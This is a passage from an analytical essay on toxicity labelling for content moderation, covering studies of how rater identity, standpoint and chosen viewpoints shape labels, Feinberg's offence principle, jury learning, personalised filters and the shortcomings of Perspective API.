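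The rater pools in *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* were much larger. Each of the 25,500 comments was rated by five African Americans, five LGBTQ people and five people who belonged to neither group. A third of the comments mentioned African Americans and a third LGBTQ people. All the raters were Americans aged 18 to 35 who had passed a test. The researchers left ambiguous questions about the two groups out of the test to avoid teaching the raters a "correct" answer.

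The average ratings from a targeted group's pool and the control pool differed by at least one point on the four-point scale for about one comment in eight. Of these comments, 71% mentioned one of the groups, compared with about half of the comments with identical averages. So the raters' identity mattered more when a comment mentioned one of the groups.

The differences between the rater pools went in both directions and largely cancelled out. The LGBTQ pool was slightly more likely than the control pool to call a comment toxic. If it called 100 comments in 1,000 toxic, the control pool would call about 96 toxic. The African American pool did not differ significantly from the control pool on toxicity, although it labeled more comments as threats and identity attacks and fewer as insults.

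One comment described homosexuality as a deviation from normal human behaviour. All five LGBTQ raters called it toxic and none of the control raters did. Another comment read "I feel the same fear for the gay members of my family." Four of the five control raters called it toxic, but no LGBTQ rater did. The LGBTQ raters seem to have been right both times, recognising an insult in calm language and not objecting to a sympathetic comment just because it mentioned gay people.

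Other cases are less clear. One commenter sarcastically predicted that people would call a gunman mentally ill instead of a terrorist because he was white. All five control raters found this toxic, and none of the African American raters did. The African American raters may have recognised a fair complaint about a double standard, or they may have been less sensitive to a remark that some white readers would take personally. The researchers chose these examples from the comments with the largest differences between the two pools. With only five raters per pool and 25,500 comments, some large differences would arise by chance.

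The researchers say they used raters' identities as a proxy for expertise because activists are hard to recruit in large numbers. In Fazelpour and Fleisher's view, using identity as a proxy for expertise needs justification.

### Predicting the targeted group's opinion

Members of a small group will be missing from most panels of five annotators. Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023), in *When the Majority is Wrong*, tried to fill this gap with a model that estimates their ratings. One part of the system predicts which group a comment targets. Another predicts an annotator's rating from the comment and a description of that person, such as a 55- to 64-year-old white woman who thinks religion is very important. The system combines the two to estimate how members of the targeted group would rate the comment.

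The researchers tested the system on ratings collected by Kumar and colleagues. On a scale from 0 to 4, its predictions of the targeted group's average rating were off by 0.59, compared with 0.76 for a model given no information about the annotators. The system was less good at identifying the target. In a sample of 100 comments, it identified exactly the right group or groups for 58 and was at least partly right for 81.

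Annotators' opinions predicted their ratings as well as their demographics did. Giving a model annotators' race, gender, politics and other traits reduced its error in predicting individual ratings from 0.88 to 0.79. Giving it their online habits and their views on technology and toxic content instead reduced the error by the same amount. This fits the idea that outlook matters as well as group membership.

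Some of the improvement may have come from recognising individual annotators. Fewer than 9% of the combinations of answers belonged to more than one annotator, and most annotators had probably rated other comments in the training data. Orlikowski and colleagues found that unique profiles explained much of the apparent benefit of demographics in their own experiments.

Even a model that perfectly predicted what the group thinks would not show whether the group is right. Fleisig and colleagues argue that targeted people are usually well placed to judge because they have relevant experience, but they assume this in their experiment. They also warn against treating a group as if all its members agreed, and recommend using the model to find comments to ask the community about, not to replace asking.

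Asking a general-purpose language model to play a member of the group is a riskier shortcut. Sarumi and colleagues prompted Llama 2, an older model, to label the Brexit tweets as various personas. Its labels as a Muslim man who had migrated to the UK most resembled those of two annotators from the Western control group. Labels also agreed far more across personas than across the human annotators, with an alpha between 0.55 and 0.81 for the personas.

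### Does recalling experience change the labels?

Annotators who have relevant experience may not think about it while working through a list of comments. In *Activating the Annotator*, Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed (2026) tested whether a conversation beforehand would make a difference. They recruited 104 people in the US and Canada, half of whom had relevant experience. These were migrants for posts about immigration, members of religious minorities for posts about religion, and women or LGBTQ people for posts about gender and sexuality.

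Each person rated ten of the 30 posts from 1 (not harmful) to 5 (clearly harmful). The posts were artificial and contained no slurs. The researchers designed them to pass as ordinary opinions but mean something different to readers with direct experience of the targeted group.

Before labelling, 60 participants read about a local dispute, such as a town hall meeting over housing for migrants. They then answered up to five questions from a language model about their own connection to the subject. The model turned their answers into a short first-person account, which they could reread as they labelled. The other 44 labelled the posts without this preparation.

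Recruiting people with relevant experience made no detectable difference to the harm ratings (p = .61), although these annotators said the posts felt more relevant to them.

The conversation had a clearer effect. It raised the average harm rating from 2.78 to 3.12 and the share of "clearly harmful" ratings from 9.5% to 17.3%. It also lowered agreement, from an alpha of 0.111 to 0.066. Harm ratings rose somewhat more among people without the relevant experience.

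Munir and colleagues call the study preliminary. The sample was small, and over half the participants were in the immigration group, which also served as a pilot. The criteria for relevant experience were crude, since a straight woman would have counted as experienced for a post about gay men. The result (p = .61) therefore doesn't show that experience is irrelevant. The result is still surprising because the researchers designed the posts to make experience matter.

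It is also unclear whether the conversation improved anyone's judgement. The researchers analysed the reasons 24 participants gave for their labels. Participants cited their own experience, group membership or a kind of rhetoric they recognised in 51% of explanations with the conversation, compared with 21% without it. But several annotators gave a post a lower rating because they were unfamiliar with the kind of talk it resembled. This is a bad reason, because someone who has never heard a coded insult is not in a good position to call it harmless.

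Munir and colleagues welcome the lower agreement because they wanted to bring out a range of readings. But agreement would also fall if people had begun to read their own stories into the posts. They acknowledge that participants may have given higher ratings because they guessed the study's purpose, and that the model's account may have influenced how people saw their own experience. They also warn that someone could use this kind of procedure to manufacture the labels they want.

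The experiment is a weak test of the claim that a standpoint is an achievement. Standpoint theorists mean a long, collective effort to understand oppression, and answering a language model's questions for a few minutes may bring back memories without producing that understanding.

### Disagreement within a community

If belonging to a group made people reliable judges of abuse aimed at it, its members should mostly agree, at least about clear questions. Chance and colleagues tested this with slurs that some of their targets have reclaimed. They chose 100 posts for each of three slurs, which target gay people, Black people and women. Twenty-one members of the targeted communities labelled the posts, six or nine for each slur.

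The annotators said whether each use was derogatory, whom it targeted, and whether they would want a moderation system to report it. They answered the last question twice, once supposing that the author belonged to the group and once supposing that the author did not. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha for some of their answers:

| Slur against | Is it derogatory? | Report it if the author is a member? | Report it if the author is an outsider? |
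|---|---|---|---|
| Gay people | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| Women | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Black people | 0.19 | 0.17 | −0.06 |

No question had an alpha above 0.33. Chance and colleagues then interviewed seven of the annotators, whose histories help explain the low agreement. One trans annotator did not feel entitled to use the slur against gay people because they thought gay men who are not trans had reclaimed it. Others had first heard the slur against women used as misogyny and heard friendlier uses only later, at college or online.

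The researchers conclude that the disagreement reflects real differences within communities rather than error. Some of it surely does, but much of it could come from missing context. For example, one reader thought a post about a "lemonade moment" referred to the singer Beyoncé, while another thought it was nonsense. Several posts used the anti-gay slur in its British sense of "cigarette". Showing annotators the thread and the author's profile might have settled many such cases. The annotators also received no training, and the researchers did not ask them to label any posts twice.

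The study doesn't show whether members judge these posts better than outsiders do, because no outsiders labelled them. Outsiders might have agreed with each other even less, or they might have agreed more because they objected to every slur. The study does show that a dataset maker can't treat one or two members' labels as the community's judgment. If there is a fact about whether a particular use of a slur is derogatory, and two members disagree about it, at least one of them is wrong.

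### Better judgement or only different judgement?

To find out whether women judge sexism better than men, we would need to know more than how often each group objects. Imagine a test with 50 sexist remarks and 50 harmless remarks on the same subjects:

| Annotators | Sexist remarks flagged | Harmless remarks flagged | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 30 | 15 | 65% |
| Women, if they are only stricter | 40 | 25 | 65% |
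| Women, if they judge better | 40 | 10 | 80% |

Women could flag more remarks than men whether or not they are better at telling sexist remarks from harmless ones. Average ratings and odds don't show whether they are better at it.

*Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* contains something close to such a test. The researchers trained a classifier on each pool's labels and tried it on HateCheck, a collection of short examples written to check whether classifiers can tell hate speech from similar harmless text. They also tried it on comments from Civil Comments. The scores give the chance that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen toxic example above a randomly chosen harmless one, so a classifier cannot do well just by being strict:

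| Source of training labels | HateCheck | Civil Comments |
|---|---|---|
| Control pool | 0.746 | 0.903 |
| LGBTQ pool | 0.792 | 0.869 |
| African American pool | 0.709 | 0.914 |

The classifier trained on the LGBTQ pool's labels scored highest on HateCheck and lowest on Civil Comments. The low Civil Comments score is weak evidence against the LGBTQ raters because ordinary annotators supplied the answers for that test, and the classifier may have lost points for detecting toxicity they missed. HateCheck is more informative because its examples were written with particular answers in mind. Its results modestly support the view that the LGBTQ raters judged toxicity better, but they don't support the same view about the African American raters, and each result comes from a single classifier.

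Testing whether targeted groups and activists judge toxicity better requires correct answers that don't come from the groups being compared. The source of those answers depends on what the label means. If "toxic" means likely to drive women out of a discussion, a site could record which comments women leave after and see whose labels best predicted this. If the dispute is about what a comment means, researchers could have people label the text alone, then show them the thread or ask the author what they meant. The better judges are those whose first labels more often hold up given the new information. Members of a targeted group might do very well on coded insults and reclaimed words but no better than others on ordinary threats.

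Neither check can establish that a remark is unjust. We have to look at people's reasons to do that, as Fazelpour and Fleisher recommend. Researchers could show annotators the explanations of people who disagreed with them, without saying who wrote each one. If women's explanations often changed men's minds but men's rarely changed women's, that would be some evidence that the women noticed something the men missed. It would not be proof, since a bad argument can be persuasive and a prejudiced reader can resist a good one.

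### The burden on the people who label

If targeted people judge some comments better, using their knowledge means asking them to read abuse about themselves. In the study by Munir and colleagues, several participants also told a language model about discrimination, religious hostility or insecure immigration status they had experienced. They earned 15 to 20 Canadian dollars an hour. The researchers limited the conversation to five turns and did not press people who said little about sensitive subjects, but they recognise that the emotional labour burdens the workers.

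*Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* tried to limit the harm to raters by choosing comments so that Perspective rated no more than 30% of them as likely to be toxic. It also gave raters a chatroom to discuss the work. The limit protects raters from obvious abuse, but less well from the polite insults that a classifier tends to miss. Raters' knowledge is most useful for judging those insults.

The belief that only targeted people can recognise abuse adds to their burden, because it leaves nobody else to share the work. If Tilton is right that outsiders can learn to recognise it, a dataset maker could ask members of the targeted group about coded language and disputed cases, write down their explanations, and train other people to label the rest.

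The burden may also affect the labels. Fifty-four people applied to join the study of reclaimed slurs, but only 21 finished, each receiving a $45 gift card. Chance and colleagues do not report why the others left. If the people most distressed by slurs are the most likely to drop out, the labels will understate how harmful the whole group would have found the posts.

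## Who may choose the viewpoint?

A person can be the best judge of a matter without having the right to decide it. A doctor may know better than a patient which treatment would work, but the patient decides whether to have it. A dataset maker who labels from a chosen viewpoint therefore needs a reason to trust that viewpoint and a separate reason to impose it on people who don't share it.

### Four claims to decide

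The people whom a comment affects most have an obvious claim to choose the viewpoint. If remarks like "women need to be protected" drive women out of a forum, leaving them up harms women. But hiding the remark affects the man who wrote it. And if the people most affected are those most upset, white supremacists could claim the right to remove news of a civil-rights victory from their forum. We can answer that the news doesn't wrong them, but that is already a moral judgement about the comment. Being affected also seems a better reason to give someone a hearing than to let them decide, just as a court hears a man's complaint about his neighbour's noise but doesn't let him decide the case.

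Another view is that every user should count equally, because a site's rules bind them all. A group that makes up a tenth of the users will then lose every vote in which all the others disagree with it. *Jury Learning* (Gordon et al., 2022) points out that governments usually limit majority rule for this reason, for example by adding a second legislative chamber. A vote among current users also leaves out anyone who has already left because of abuse. Ordinary consensus labels have an even weaker democratic claim, since the crowd workers who supply them may never use the site.

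The owner of a forum can set its rules. A knitting forum, for example, may ban political posts without claiming that they are toxic. This right is strongest when users can easily go elsewhere. It lets the owner hide a remark, but it doesn't make the label "toxic" true. The owner may not have chosen the labels either, because a small newspaper that installs somebody else's classifier also adopts their definition of toxicity and their annotators' judgments. *Discipline and Label* (Smart, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a prevailing assumption that whoever pays for annotation may dictate what the labels mean, while annotators seldom get a chance to object. This explains who has power over the labels but doesn't justify that power.

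Finally, each reader could decide for herself. A woman who is tired of reading that women need protection can hide such remarks without proving that they are sexist. But this doesn't give her the right to decide what other people can read.

These claims conflict less than they seem to, because they support different decisions. The reader's claim is strongest when deciding what appears on her own screen, and the owner's is strongest when deciding what the forum is about. But a dataset maker rarely knows which decision a label will be used for. One site may use it to hide a comment from a single reader, and another may use it to delete the comment for everyone.

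### When does offence justify a restriction?

Whoever decides, the fact that a comment offends people may not be a good enough reason to restrict it. The best-known account of when it is comes from the philosopher Joel Feinberg, in *Offense to Others* (1985), the second volume of Feinberg's *The Moral Limits of the Criminal Law*. Feinberg's Offense Principle is, in paraphrase:

> There is always a good reason for a criminal prohibition if it would probably prevent serious offence to other people, and if nothing else would prevent it equally well without sacrificing more of what we value.

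Feinberg asks readers to imagine a bus on which other passengers eat vomit or mutilate a corpse. *Regulating Offense, Nurturing Offense* (Simpson, 2018) explains how this example supports the offence principle. The acts may harm nobody, but they seize the attention of a passenger who is on her way to an important appointment and can't reasonably get off. Offence therefore interferes with her liberty, as a nuisance like a foul smell or a noisy neighbour would, and liberals who value liberty have a reason to prevent it.

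Other considerations can outweigh this reason. Brubaker's 1986 review, also called *Offense to Others*, lists the factors in the balance. The first three rows below concern how serious the offence is, and the others how reasonable the conduct is:

| Factor | "Women need to be protected" in a news site's comments |
|---|---|
| Magnitude of the offence | Slight for most readers, perhaps considerable for some women |
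| How easily people can avoid it | They can skip one comment, but regular readers will meet others like it |
| Whether they exposed themselves to it voluntarily | Partly, since they chose to read the comments |
| Importance to the speaker | Possibly a sincere conviction |
| Social value | It contributes to a public debate |
| Less offensive alternatives | He could post it on another site |
| Nature of the place | More appropriate under an article on women's safety than in a women's support group |
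| Spite or malice | Probably none |

Annotators who report how offended they feel provide information about only the first row, so somebody else has to consider the rest. Feinberg also gives free expression special protection. In his view, the law may never ban an opinion for being offensive, but it may sometimes ban an offensive way of expressing it. The polite remark about women would therefore stay legal however offended the annotators felt. A website that hides a comment does much less to its author than a criminal court could, so it can reasonably act on weaker grounds.

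Feinberg doesn't ask whether people are reasonable to take offence, because he thinks it dangerous for officials to judge citizens' emotions. Simester and von Hirsch call the result "aesthetic majoritarianism" and worry that the law could then forbid begging. They add that punishment condemns the offender, so the state must be able to say what he did wrong, and it isn't enough to say that many people disliked it. This seems right, and it applies to some extent to websites too, because calling a comment toxic also condemns it.

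Feinberg knew that prejudice could make people disgusted by innocent behaviour. In an earlier chapter, *Hard Cases for the Harm Principle*, he required that conduct be likely to offend almost everybody, "not just some shifting majority or special interest group". This protects unpopular minorities from the majority's disgust, but it does little for a group that other people insult. A coded slur that offends only its targets would not meet the requirement, nor would a benevolent stereotype that only some women mind.

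Some people are offended merely to know that an act is taking place, such as the desecration of a religious icon in private. Brubaker explains that, for Feinberg, these people are really complaining that the act is wrong, and a liberal state may not ban acts just for being immoral. On the same reasoning, someone who never visits a forum can't demand that it remove a comment just because knowing about the comment offends them. They would have to show that the comment harms someone.

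### Can protecting people from offence create more of it?

Simpson accepts that offence can interfere with liberty but argues that regulating it may make matters worse. Simpson distinguishes *raw* offence, an immediate aversion, from *processed* offence, which lasts longer and depends on how a person interprets what happened. A woman who unexpectedly sees a man's genitals may have the same first reaction whether he is a flasher or an athlete whose shorts have split, but she is much more likely to stay upset if he is a flasher.

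The rest of the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Whether raw offence fades or becomes processed offence depends partly on how seriously people's culture takes such feelings.
2. Laws influence what a culture takes seriously. For example, restrictions on smoking have helped to make it seem shameful.
3. A law against offensive conduct encourages people to regard their own offence as important.
4. The law therefore tends to increase offence, and with it the interference with liberty that was the reason for having the law.

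Simpson calls this the Backfiring Problem. It can arise even if nobody exaggerates or goes looking for insults. But the argument depends on how people respond to laws, and Simpson concedes that evidence could count against it. A law might also deter more offence than it creates, so the problem is a reason for caution but doesn't prove that regulation fails.

It is also sometimes good for people to take more offence. Rules against sexual harassment may have led victims to take seriously what they used to play down. Simpson welcomes this, and grants that a rule's tendency to increase offence is probably nothing to worry about when the conduct is objectively offensive. But people deeply disagree about which conduct is objectively offensive, and Simpson thinks a liberal state shouldn't take sides on, for example, whether religious satire merits offence. This argument is weaker for websites, since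 a forum for Catholics may take sides on religious satire. Simpson also leaves room for laws against hate speech, because their defenders generally appeal to harm rather than offence.

Suppose a site adopts the most easily offended viewpoint and labels a comment toxic if even one annotator objects. If each of five annotators has an independent 10% chance of objecting to a harmless comment, the site will label 41% of harmless comments toxic (1 − 0.9⁵). With 15 annotators, the figure is 79%. A larger panel, which normally makes a majority vote more reliable, makes this rule much stricter. To help classifiers miss fewer toxic posts, Pachinger, Goldzycher and colleagues (2025), in *A Disaggregated Dataset on English Offensiveness Containing Spans*, tried a milder approach that gives extra weight to a minority who find a post toxic. They found that classifiers could learn effectively from such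 labels.

If Simpson is right, the filter could also become stricter over time. Users who notice that the site removes whatever anyone objects to might begin to dwell on remarks they would once have forgotten. Annotators recruited from those users would then object to more comments, and a classifier retrained on their labels would remove more. This is a guess, and a website probably influences people's attitudes less than the law does. Users who never learn why a comment disappeared would not be encouraged to dwell on similar remarks.

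A site can still ask targeted groups or activists, because they are not necessarily the most easily offended, as Waseem's comparison of activists with crowd workers showed. It can also ask women whether a comment relies on a stereotype, which uses their knowledge without making the label depend on whether they are offended.

### Choosing judges requires a judgement

Suppose a dataset maker chooses women to label sexism because they are competent judges of it. To know that they are competent, the maker has to know which remarks are sexist. The maker could ask experts, but would then need a reason to trust them, which raises the same problem. Choosing women on the grounds that they deserve protection from sexist remarks doesn't help, since the maker must already have decided which remarks wrong them. The result is a regress, because every choice of judges depends on an earlier judgement about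 what is toxic, which somebody also had to make.

Appealing to an ordinary person won't stop the regress, because we would still have to decide whose sensibilities are ordinary. *Offensive Conduct* criticises the legal concept of a "standard person" and rejects measuring the seriousness of offence by how most people react.

The regress doesn't make every choice arbitrary. Nearly everyone agrees that a death threat is toxic and that "thanks for the link" isn't, so a dataset maker can use such comments to exclude careless or hostile annotators. But an annotator who recognises death threats may not recognise benevolent sexism, so these easy comments are little help in deciding who should judge the hard ones, where the choice of judges matters.

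A dataset maker can instead simply state a value. A site might say, for example, that it wants women to take part without having to read that they are helpless. It can then choose the annotators who best identify comments that work against this aim. Which annotators do this best is largely a factual question. As with a written policy, people who reject the aim can at least see it and argue against it.

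Another answer is to choose the judges by a fair procedure. People who disagree about toxicity may still agree to elect a panel, draw one by lot or negotiate its membership, which gives the losers some reason to accept the result. But somebody has to decide who may take part, and even a fair vote can produce a bad rule.

A site could also offer filters based on several viewpoints and let users choose. Nobody would then have to settle the dispute for everyone, and users could abandon a filter that worked badly. But a filter can be popular because it matches its users' prejudices. The site would still have to choose a default, which many people would probably never change.

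Fair procedures and competition can both make a choice of viewpoint more acceptable, but someone must first decide whom to include or which filters to offer. Openly stating the value behind that decision is therefore the only answer that every site needs.

### Filling the seats of a jury

Jury learning, the method that Gordon and colleagues propose, requires a site's operator to say whose judgement should count. The operator fills twelve seats with descriptions, such as "Black woman" or "conservative man". For each new comment, the system then does the following:

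1. It predicts how every annotator in an existing dataset would rate the comment.
2. It fills the seats with randomly chosen annotators who fit the descriptions, and averages their predicted ratings.
3. It repeats the draw 100 times and takes the median of the averages as the verdict.

Nobody asks the jurors about the comment, and they never discuss it. The operator can vary the jury by topic, for example by giving women six seats whenever a tweet contains "#MeToo".

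The system can also show an operator the smallest change to the jury that would reverse a verdict. Suppose women would rate "women need to be protected" at 1.4 on average and men at 0.7, on a scale from 0 to 4, and that an average above 1 counts as toxic. A jury of six women and six men averages 1.05, so the remark counts as toxic. Replacing one woman with a man lowers the average to 0.99, so it no longer does.

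Gordon and colleagues trained the system on the ratings that Kumar and colleagues had collected. Its predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for a standard classifier that predicts the same rating for every annotator. The improvement was largest for Black annotators, for whom the average error fell from 1.12 to 0.65. A version given annotators' groups but not their identities was off by 0.81, so most of the improvement came from learning how individuals rate. A juror's group is therefore a rather poor guide to how that juror will vote.

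Eighteen moderators from Discord and Reddit designed juries for an imaginary platform, and the researchers could analyse sixteen of the juries. Compared with the dataset's annotators, who were 74% White, the juries had 2.9 times the share of non-White jurors and 31.5 times the share of non-binary jurors. On average, their verdicts differed from a standard classifier's on 13.6% of comments, especially those that annotators had disagreed about. Some of these differences in verdicts may have come from the change of model rather than the choice of jurors. The researchers didn't report how often jury learning would have reversed the classifier's verdicts with the dataset's original mix of annotators.

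Thirteen of the sixteen moderators said they wanted diversity, equal representation or fairness, and ten gave priority to groups that the sample comments targeted. Three considered how likely a group was to rate as toxic the comments that other groups would. These three were choosing annotators partly by the ratings they expected, which is an example of the regress. The form limited all the moderators' choices to race, gender and politics, so they couldn't ask for people who had experienced abuse or studied it.

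Jury learning leaves open who should be on the jury. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that an operator who selects racist jurors will get a racist classifier, and that a platform could use the jury to evade blame for its decisions. They want operators to publish the composition of their juries so that people can challenge it, much as parties in an American court can challenge the improper removal of a juror. Publishing this information would help, but someone would still have to rule on the challenges.

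The predictions may also be wrong. Most people in this dataset had rated only about 20 comments, and *Capturing Perspectives of Crowdsourced Annotators in Subjective Learning Tasks* warns that models of individual annotators are unreliable for those who supplied few labels. An operator could therefore give a seat to a Black woman and get a predicted vote that she would not have cast.

### A filter for every reader

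*Who Decides What Is Harmful?* (Gajewska, Wawer and colleagues, 2026) leaves much of the choice to individual readers. Kumar and colleagues had already found that personal thresholds suited people better than thresholds for demographic groups. The 2026 paper's system, PRISM, gives each reader thresholds for ten features of a comment, such as insult, dehumanisation and violence. One language model examines the comment and consults up to three others, which play a sociologist, a linguist and a psychologist. If they disagree, it can add a model that imitates the reader. Another model combines their opinions and decides whether to hide the comment.

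The thresholds change as the reader hides comments:

new threshold = (1 − α) × old threshold + α × severity of the hidden comment

The learning rate α starts near 0.3 and falls to 0.1 after 100 ratings. If a new reader has a threshold of 0.6 for insults and hides a comment with an insult score of 0.4, the threshold falls to about 0.54. But the published rule also lowers the threshold in every other category where it is above the comment's score. If the same comment scores 0 for violence, a violence threshold of 0.6 falls to about 0.42, although the reader has shown no new sensitivity to violence. Thresholds rise only when she sees a comment that scores well above them and leaves it alone, which she can't do with comments the filter has already hidden. This resembles Simpson's Backfiring Problem, except that the filter may become more sensitive even if the reader does not.

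Gajewska and colleagues tested PRISM on 100 profiles built from past annotators' labels, not on people using a website. They measured macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for hateful and neutral comments. A filter with one profile for everyone scored 61.8%, a single language model with personal profiles scored 74.5%, and the full system scored 81.5%. In another team's study, BERTweet, a classifier with no personalisation, scored 80.5% on the same dataset. The tests differed, so the two scores aren't strictly comparable, but the one-profile filter was clearly a weak baseline.

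PRISM hid 750 of the 752 comments that annotators had found hateful, but also 311 of the 950 they had found acceptable, or about a third. The researchers defend this balance by arguing that seeing hateful content is usually worse for a reader than missing something harmless. That may be true for somebody recovering from harassment, but a reader trying to follow an argument might rather see some hateful comments than miss harmless ones. Even a personal filter can therefore reflect its designers' view of which mistakes are worse.

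Gajewska and colleagues also worry that personal filters make victims responsible for their own safety, since somebody has to read abuse to flag it. They suggest that readers could subscribe to profiles written by civil-society organisations. One reader might choose a feminist group's profile while another chooses a church's. This would spare both much of the work and let their viewpoints compete.

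A personal filter protects people much less from harm that reaches them through others. Suppose a woman's filter hides the remark "women need to be protected", while her manager's filter shows it to him along with twenty approving replies. He becomes more confident in his opinion and keeps her off the better-paid night shift. Her filter prevented the offence but not this harm, and it also left her no chance to answer the remark. If somebody posts her home address, hiding the post from her could put her in greater danger.

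Such cases need rules that apply whatever a reader has chosen. Gajewska and colleagues make the platform responsible for a baseline of safety and reserve personal filters for cases that depend heavily on context, but they don't say what the baseline should cover or who should set it. If it covers only threats and private addresses, the manager will still see the remark about women. If it also covers benevolent sexism, the site overrides his filter and owes him a reason that doesn't depend on another reader's preferences.

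## What can a dataset built on one viewpoint represent?

Once somebody has chosen a viewpoint, the dataset records only what is toxic from that viewpoint. A simple formula helps to show what this leaves out:

> y = f(x, v)

Here x is a comment, v is a viewpoint and y is the label. The viewpoint could be a written policy, a group of annotators or a single person, together with the instructions they follow. For "women need to be protected", y might be "toxic" if v is a group of feminist activists and "not toxic" if v is a church's moderators. If the members of a group disagree, y can be the share who object. *From Fallback to Frontline* (Amin, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines a group's judgement this way, as the average of what its members would say about the comment.

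The formula doesn't settle whether toxicity is objective. A realist can accept it and add that some viewpoints are right more often than others.

A dataset built on one viewpoint records how someone with that viewpoint would judge each comment. Researchers can use it to count how many comments are toxic by that standard and to train a model to reproduce those judgments. If annotators label some comments twice, researchers can also test how consistently they apply the viewpoint. But researchers can't use the dataset to work out how people with other viewpoints would label the same comments.

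A dataset labeled from one viewpoint doesn't show how contested a comment is among a site's users. If five activists label each comment, their split votes show which comments activists find hard to judge. All five may agree about "women need to be protected", even if it divides the site's users more than any other comment.

A single column of labels also can't show whether the viewpoint is right. A model that copies the viewpoint perfectly copies its mistakes too, and a test based on the same labels will count those mistakes as correct.

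### How much does one viewpoint reveal about another?

Suppose viewpoints A and B each label the same 100 comments. A marks 30 as toxic, B marks 40, and they share 20:

| | B: toxic | B: not toxic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: toxic | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| A: not toxic | 20 | 50 | 70 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

A and B agree on 70 comments, the 20 that both call toxic and the 50 that neither does. A model that copies A perfectly would score 100% on A's labels and 70% on B's. It would find only half of the comments that B calls toxic, and a third of the comments it flagged would be harmless according to B. Collecting more labels from A would not improve its score on B's labels, because it already copies A perfectly.

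Testing on A's labels can even favour the model that is worse for B. Suppose a second model flags everything A does, plus the 20 comments that only B calls toxic. It scores 80% on A's labels and 90% on B's, so a researcher who had only A's labels would reject it.

Now suppose we have A's labels and know only that B called 40 comments toxic. Let k be the number that both call toxic. Then A alone flags 30 − k comments and B alone flags 40 − k, so they agree on the rest:

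agreement = 100 − (30 − k) − (40 − k) = 30 + 2k

Since k can be anything from 0 to 30, agreement can be anything from 30 to 90. If we didn't know B's total either, agreement could be anything from 0 to 100.

A fairly small sample would be enough to estimate how often B agrees with A. If B labels 400 comments chosen at random from a large dataset and agrees with A on 70% of them, the agreement rate across the whole dataset is probably between 65% and 75%. A site would then know roughly how well A's labels can stand in for B's, but not how B would label any particular one of the remaining comments.

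### When one viewpoint became the standard

Perspective's crowd workers and their instructions amounted to one viewpoint, but many people used its scores as a general measure of toxicity. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 241 papers that use or study the service. In 83, researchers mainly tested Perspective or compared it with other classifiers. In another 140, they used it as a measuring tool, 50 to study online discussion, 61 to evaluate language models, and 29 to filter language models' training text.

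Some of these papers drew conclusions that the scores could not support. They used toxicity scores to answer questions about hate speech, political incivility or the safety of language models, without acknowledging the difference. Hartmann and colleagues cite a test that compared Perspective's scores with people's judgements of incivility in tweets from members of the US Congress. The F1 score never rose above 0.33 at any threshold the researchers chose.

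Hartmann and colleagues also question whether toxic comments drive people away, citing an experiment in which people spent less time on social media after researchers removed toxic content from their feeds. A comment that keeps most readers arguing could still make some women leave, so the experiment doesn't refute the idea, but it is a good reason to specify which readers a label is about.

Jigsaw also retrained Perspective without always announcing it. Retraining was reasonable, since slurs and coded language change, but anyone who compared an old score with a new one was then comparing two versions of v. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) measured the effect on RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of about 100,000 sentence openings that researchers use to test whether language models produce toxic text.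 About 21,700 of the openings had scored above 0.5, the usual cut-off, in 2020, but only about 11,700 did when the researchers rescored them in February 2023.

The changes also affected HELM, a public ranking of language models that was then about six months old. Its maintainers scored a model's output when they added the model and kept that score, so the scores came from different versions of Perspective. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the output of all 37 models. Only 13 scores changed, but this led to 24 changes of rank. One OpenAI model rose from 35th place to 23rd although its output was the same.

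Some projects used Perspective both to label a model's training data and to evaluate the result. Similarly, a model trained and tested on annotator A's labels can score perfectly while missing half of what annotator B calls toxic. Developers also used Perspective to remove toxic text from the data for training language models. Because it flagged harmless African American English and reclaimed slurs too often, this filtering probably removed a disproportionate amount of some communities' writing. Testing the finished models with Perspective would not have revealed the loss.

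Hartmann and colleagues argue that these practices amplified Perspective's errors, though they acknowledge they did not measure by how much. They also warn against concluding that Perspective was worse than its competitors. Jigsaw published much more about its system than other companies did about theirs, which made its faults easier to find.

### Why did German text score higher?

A model may copy a viewpoint badly even when the viewpoint stays the same. For *Toxic Bias* (2023), Nogara, Pierri and colleagues used software to translate 1.2 million German tweets about COVID-19 vaccines into English. Perspective's median toxicity score was 0.132 for the German tweets and 0.012 for the translations.

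Translation software might have softened the insults, so the researchers ran further checks. Italian tweets scored about the same in English as in Italian. When they translated Italian tweets into both German and English, the German versions again scored higher. Even summaries of Wikipedia articles scored higher in German than in English.

A site that removed everything scoring above 0.7 from 10,000 of the vaccine tweets would have removed ten times more in German than in English translation. The median increase across the thresholds the researchers tried was about 430%.

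The high German scores look more like the result of a technical fault than of stricter German-speaking annotators. A few values, identical to eight decimal places, made up more than 10% of the scores for tweets from German-speaking countries, while scores for other languages were spread out smoothly. The researchers could not trace the repeated values to particular words or to letters such as "ä", and they could not investigate further without access to the model. Perspective's users therefore could not tell whether a high score for a German comment reflected the annotators' viewpoint or a defect in the model.

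Some abuse was also scored too low. Hartmann and colleagues cite a Hindi insult that scored 0.10, although the same insult in English scored 0.97.

Jigsaw is closing Perspective partly because there is now less demand for a standalone tool, and it will not directly help users move to another. After 31 December 2026, nobody will be able to score a new comment with Perspective or check an old score. Hartmann and colleagues have saved its scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets, so researchers can still study those scores. They have also asked Jigsaw to release the annotation guidelines and the versions of the model for each language.

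The viewpoint built into Perspective will partly outlast the service, because sites that switch to Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, will still rely on Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. Detoxify was trained on data that Jigsaw released for its public contests.

### Can missing viewpoints be recovered?

Nobody can work out B's labels from A's alone, so researchers need other information about B. One option is to collect a few labels from B and predict the rest. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* tested this in October 2026 with 15 algorithms on 46 English datasets, covering hate speech, politeness and other subjects. Each algorithm learned from most of the ratings in a dataset and then predicted the rest.

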